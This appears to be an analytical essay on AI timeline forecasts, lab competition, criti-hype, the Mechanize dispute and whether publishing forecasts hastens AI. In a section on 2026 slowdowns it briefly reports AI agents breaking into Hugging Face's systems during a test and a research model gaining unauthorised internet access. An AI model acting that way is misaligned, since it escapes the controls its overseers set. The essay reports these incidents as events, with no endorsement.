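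Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. On 24 November, Aschenbrenner told his investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026). He also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) that he admitted one of the key curves, for how fast Claude would automate Anthropic's research, was assumed rather than fitted to data. His stake in Anthropic had grown about fifteenfold since early 2025, and his wife is Amodei's chief of staff. All this is a good reason to check his assumptions, though it doesn't make his forecast wrong.

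### Anthropic's reasons for competing

By 2023 Anthropic was telling investors that time was short. That April TechCrunch reported on a fundraising deck in which the company planned to raise as much as $5 billion and to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic predicted in the deck that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this had to invest quickly. In September Amazon agreed to put in up to $4 billion. But Amazon also gained a big customer for its cloud and its own AI chips, so it had good reason to invest whether or not it believed the prediction.

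In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would get ahead by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that agreed to support it. Eventually even its rivals would find it better to join the coalition than to fight it.

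Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knew how to control AGI, so a race to build it would end with the machines in charge, whichever country finished first. He wanted governments to restrict AGI for their own safety and to compete on AI tools that people could control. Tegmark's objection holds only if control is as hard as he thinks. If Anthropic could solve control with a lead of a year or two, the entente might work, but a race tends to use up the lead.

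Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company justified competing by arguing that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It also hoped to influence policy and the rest of the industry. The company had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but held it back because it did not want to speed up the race. The delay is good evidence that the founders were sincere, but it also shows how little one company could achieve by waiting, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway.

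All this rests on the belief that powerful AI is coming regardless, so people who care about safety should be the ones to build it. Each new company that acts on this belief makes it somewhat more likely that powerful AI will come regardless.

### Warnings and the founding of the laboratories

OpenAI began with the same belief. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and the idea of Google controlling AGI alarmed him. He and Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015.

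DeepMind raised some of its first money through people who worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence quickly, but he soon became convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and began warning about it. In 2010 Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg used the institute's annual conference to reach Peter Thiel, one of the institute's donors. Thiel's venture fund then invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up Yudkowsky's concerns, also invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round. In 2023 he told Semafor that he thought his attempt to make AI safer by investing in it had failed.

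In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so he is a good witness on that point. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much harder to believe, and he was probably teasing an opponent.

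In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought researchers had been starting to cooperate before Musk turned the matter into a quarrel over who would own the technology. On this view, the founders heard a warning not to build AGI and concluded that they should build it first. Yudkowsky would then have had no bad intentions, but the warnings could still have done harm.

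Much of the technology would have arrived without the warnings. Neural networks took off in 2012, when one trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Hassabis wanted to build AGI before he met Thiel, and could perhaps have found £1.4 million elsewhere, though few investors took AGI seriously in 2010.

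OpenAI is harder to replace. It bet on very large language models earlier than most, and Google kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public until ChatGPT pressured it to release one. Without OpenAI, chatbots might have come a year or more later, with fewer companies rushing to release them. This is a guess, but it suggests that the warnings did more to increase the number of competitors than to make AGI possible.

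### Criti-hype

Some scholars argue more broadly that warning about a technology advertises it. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims and spreads them. He complained that critics merely turned start-ups' promises into horror stories. For example, a critic who says that a social media company can control people's minds could help the company sell advertising.

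Emily Bender, a linguist, made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, saying it was full of AI hype. She, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers argued that it distracted people from present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing back to the grant proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", whose authors needed an appealing label for a mixed bag of research. But without results, hype could bring in money only for a while. Bender recounts that American and British funders cut their support after critical reports in 1966 and 1973, when results fell short of the promises.

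In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They write that alarming claims have helped prominent Silicon Valley figures win attention, political power and venture capital. However, their review examined the papers' assumptions and did not track where investors' money went.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such a loop might work. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time. Nobody can check the promise, and the uncertainty keeps investors interested, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. Venture capitalists fund the vision, and their funding makes it more credible. Altman's "few thousand days" fits this description quite well, but short timelines with dates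 fit it less well, because anyone can check in 2029 whether superintelligence arrived in 2028. The paper is also theoretical and does not measure how much money the promises attracted. Anthropic's revenue comes from products that customers already use.

There is some evidence that investors did not find the warnings appealing. In June 2024, Read wrote in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts* that Silicon Valley investors had become suspicious of people who focused on existential risk. AI companies also resisted some of the legislation that the warnings inspired. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, although a company can oppose regulation and still like warnings that make it look powerful.

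Forecasters who have left the companies can better answer the charge that they are selling something. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. According to The State of AI, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said his resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

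Their sacrifices are good evidence of their motives but weak evidence of their effect on investment. A sincere warning can impress investors, as Yudkowsky's early influence suggests, and a self-interested forecast can have no effect. Anthropic sold its shares to the public two months after Coxon resigned. The investors who bought them may have ignored his warning, or they may have taken it as a sign of how powerful the company's technology would soon be.

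## Tracking progress, warning against it, and deciding what to publish

Some people who study AI progress say they only measure it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and computing power, has come closest to making this an official policy. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society. Epoch would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. Without such work, he argued, a few people close to the technology would know how it was developing, while governments, journalists and outside researchers got a limited and delayed view.

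Unlike the tracking view, which is about effects, Sevilla's neutrality is about Epoch's aims. He wrote that many of Epoch's projects may help advance AI. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. It shows the public how good AI is at mathematics, but it also gave OpenAI, then the only AI company with access to the problems, a good way to check whether its models were improving.

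Sevilla has also said that both "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with their perspectives. If the two forecasts encouraged racing or spending, Epoch's data contributed by making them more persuasive. But Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could have drawn rougher trends from what the companies published, so it is hard to say how much difference Epoch made.

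### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It aimed to automate the whole economy by building simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company put its potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the combined pay of the world's workers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of the most advanced AI.

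Some of the anger came from people who had thought of Epoch as a safety organisation. Others replied that the founders of Mechanize had been open for years about their doubts that AI was dangerous. Sevilla said he too had become more sceptical of the risks and on balance supported faster development, though he stressed that his staff held varied views.

The dispute shows how forecasting could speed up AI even if nobody believed the forecasts. Researchers who design tests of tasks AI cannot yet do learn a lot about how to train it to do them, and they can take that knowledge to a company. But the same expertise is useful for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch, left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers.

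Six months later the Mechanize founders published a general defence of their work, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and in 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They also estimated that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

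Barnett and colleagues granted that countries can give up a technology that has good substitutes. America could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas. But nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop proliferation. They thought AI that could replace workers would offer such a large advantage that somebody would build it.

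In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, compared this to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He noted that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal. He thought AI had also depended on choices, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, though most people there did not expect it to succeed.

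Drago concluded that these choices had brought AGI decades closer. He cites how much experts have shortened their timelines since 2020, which is weak evidence for that figure because they could have shortened them just as much if AGI had always been closer than they thought. His examples do show that people can change when a technology arrives and which technologies come first.

Barnett and colleagues did not really deny this. They wrote that barriers can delay a technology, and that the only real choice was "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others. They ended their essay by inviting engineers to join the company and help "accelerate the inevitable". So they were mainly arguing about whether full automation will happen, while the tracking view requires that forecasts have little effect on when it happens. Someone can believe that AGI is inevitable and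 still value two more years to prepare for it.

Drago also suspected that the belief in inevitability was useful to Mechanize. AI companies are short of talented researchers, and an engineer who thinks full automation is coming anyway has less reason to refuse to work on it. If so, the claim that nobody can change the future would have a small effect on it, though Drago gave no example of anyone the claim had recruited. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objected that the essay ignored that humanity might get better at acting together. That possibility matters most for the forecasters who want governments to agree on a slowdown.

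### How the forecasts have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", estimated that in 2025 the progress they could measure was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

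In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the "AI 2027" scenario. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

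This was a big change from less than three months earlier, when Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave even odds of reaching that point before 2029. His model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate.

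Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result. Todd also underestimated progress, expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when it reached 94% by September. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, but what they predicted would happen in six months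 usually happened within six to 18 months.

A good forecasting record fits both the tracking view and its rivals, but these results count against the idea that any widely shared forecast pulls progress strongly towards itself. If that were true, superforecasters and AI researchers should have held progress back by forecasting that it would be slow. A critic could answer that the people with money listened to company leaders instead, and that those leaders were nearly right. However, the leaders also knew about unreleased models and decided how much to spend on the next ones, so their predictions were partly plans.

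Another small clue comes from 2025, when OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than "AI 2027" had predicted for the leading company, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. If short timelines had mainly been inflating investors' hopes, valuations would probably have outpaced revenue. However, this is only one company in one year.

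The political predictions did worse than the technical ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that it correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes and then become agents, but wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. "AI 2027" predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

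That failed prediction is better evidence about causation than the correct technical predictions are. Critics feared that stories about a race would lead governments to behave as the stories described, and on this point the Chinese government did not. It is weak evidence about the American government, which was a more likely audience for the scenario, and it doesn't rule out smaller effects, such as officials becoming more suspicious of each other.

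Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can predict capabilities by extending a line on a graph, but they have no such line for how the public will respond to a disaster or who will influence the president. According to Nardo, their models treat the political response as an outside input. The models are therefore poorly suited to predicting the effects of publishing a forecast, because the reaction to it is part of the political response.

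### Did the warnings slow anything down?

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post urged companies to pause or slow down. The condition removes much of the conflict between wanting to be accurate and wanting to prevent a disaster. If companies stop for two years and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong, though it will also be impossible to check.

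The same group had already tried to separate advice from prediction by presenting *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, as a recommendation to governments. In its main plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that the delay would give society more time to prepare. He also thought it was worth recommending the right thing even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

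One reader of the plan argued that it depends on political leaders coming to believe in a race to superintelligence by 2028, because otherwise they would have no reason to make a deal with China. But leaders who believe in the race may decide to try to win it, which is awkward for the forecasters.

Some AI development did slow down in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A month earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

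For the second pause, the incident is clearly the better explanation, since OpenAI stopped because of what its own model had done. The timing of the first pause also points to an incident. But warnings may have affected how people understood the incidents. In a discussion of her April 2025 essay *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore had argued that frightening incidents would help the case for a pause mainly if people had already heard that a pause could prevent them. Futerman similarly argued in the same discussion that campaigning mostly prepares an idea for when the public starts to care. If they are right, warnings and incidents could both have contributed to the pauses. Showing that warnings mattered at OpenAI would still take evidence from the people who made the decisions.

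The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only some training, so they can't have delayed AGI by much. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines in November, after both pauses had ended, so they did not think any effect of their warnings had made the forecast wrong.

The talks between the United States and China are harder to explain. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. *AI 2040* had recommended an international deal two months earlier, but its plan went much further, calling for a slowdown that each side could verify. Two governments worried about accidents would also have had reason to talk without the scenario.

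The longer history also suggests that events mattered more than the scenarios. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety, more than a year after the vice president read "AI 2027". Nardo dates the political awakening to the middle of 2026 and calls it the "Mythos moment", after one of Anthropic's models. If reading the scenario had been enough to change policy, officials would probably have acted sooner. Reading it could still have made them quicker to recognize the significance of a powerful new model.

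### What forecasters should publish

If a forecast can bring AGI closer, its author may have a reason not to publish it, even if it is accurate. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of problem an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a correct trend in computing power is an information hazard if publishing it leads a company to build a dangerous system sooner. The definition excludes Merton's bank rumour, which was false when it began because the bank was still solvent.

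Bostrom distinguished several ways in which true information can be hazardous, and three of them fit timeline forecasts quite well. An idea can be hazardous by itself, as when a demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible encourages other countries to build one. Drawing attention to public information can also add risk, so a forecast can be hazardous even if all its data were already available. A vivid description can also affect people in ways that dry prose does not, and "AI 2027" is much more vivid than a table of median forecasts. But Bostrom also warned that attempts to suppress information often backfire. For example, the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

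Ajeya Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) on a public online forum and invited detailed feedback, but asked readers not to spread it widely in forms such as graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet represent the view of her employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. These reasons were not about the forecast's effect on the AI race.

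Other people did worry that timelines themselves were dangerous. Someone on an AI safety forum reported being discouraged from estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would make it come sooner. In a 2021 exchange about this, one participant thought the worry had some basis because talk of short timelines had encouraged research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. In the participant's view, this research had contributed to OpenAI's decision to scale up aggressively. The participant still guessed that public discussion had done more good than harm.

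Another participant distinguished between saying that AGI is near and explaining how to build it. A date alone gives a researcher little to work with, but a new argument that a neglected method will lead to AGI could save a company years. Publishing scaling trends was therefore more hazardous than publishing dates in 2020, when most companies did not yet believe that making models larger would keep improving them. That hazard has since shrunk, because every leading company now knows about scaling. A forum post was also unlikely to change the plans of an AI executive who was unmoved by GPT-3.

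Keeping quiet also has downsides. If people with short timelines hide them out of caution while people with long timelines speak freely, everyone else will think that experts expect AGI later than they really do. Governments would then prepare too slowly, and researchers might dismiss short timelines as eccentric.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He accepted that publishing what models can do would attract some investment, but he thought faster progress now would partly use up later progress. If companies buy all the available chips this year, for example, the next big increase has to wait for new factories. For improvements to AI agents, he guessed that speeding up by one day now would slow later progress by half a day. He also thought an extra day would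 be worth about twice as much later, when researchers could study more dangerous systems.

If g is the number of days regained and v is the value of each relative to the day lost, the net effect of speeding up by one day is gv − 1. With Christiano's guesses this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm. But he was sympathetic to values of g anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8 if v stays at 2, so the calculation doesn't settle whether acceleration is harmful on net. He relied more on the benefits of better understanding, and made a "wild guess" that these were five to ten times as large as the harms of acceleration.

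He expected publication to do little harm, partly because the people who push AI forward hardest learn the least from it. They work with the models every day, while officials and the public have to rely on reports. One critic objected that information is useful only to people who can act on it, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they appeared. That objection was strong in 2023 and, although there is still no such plan, it is somewhat weaker now that governments have begun to talk and OpenAI has shown that it can stop a training run.

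Investors also learn from forecasts, and they can act quickly. In the comments on Elmore's essay, titotal feared that an investor who came to believe in short timelines but didn't worry about the dangers would rush to put money into the race. Ben West replied that he had feared the same thing before publishing a paper on AI progress, but had seen little sign of it happening. The venture capitalists who contacted him mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, since they could not afford a stake in the big laboratories. West admitted that the people who contacted him might not be typical. He had also noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price, though a single paper's effect on such a large company would be hard to see.

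The November update suggests that METR's publication was valuable to officials and the public but gave Anthropic little new information. Anthropic's researchers could see how much AI was speeding up their work before METR published anything. Kokotajlo, who follows the subject as closely as almost anyone outside the companies, was surprised, and officials and the public presumably knew even less than he did.

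Anthropic's rivals could have learned more from it, since a company that learns that a competitor has doubled its pace has a reason to hurry. In one mathematical model of an AI race, publishing what each side can do is safer than secrecy unless extra investment very reliably leads to victory. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. That would let outsiders check their safety work, but it could also show competitors which research to copy. An estimate of how fast a company is moving gives governments much of the same warning without revealing the research itself.
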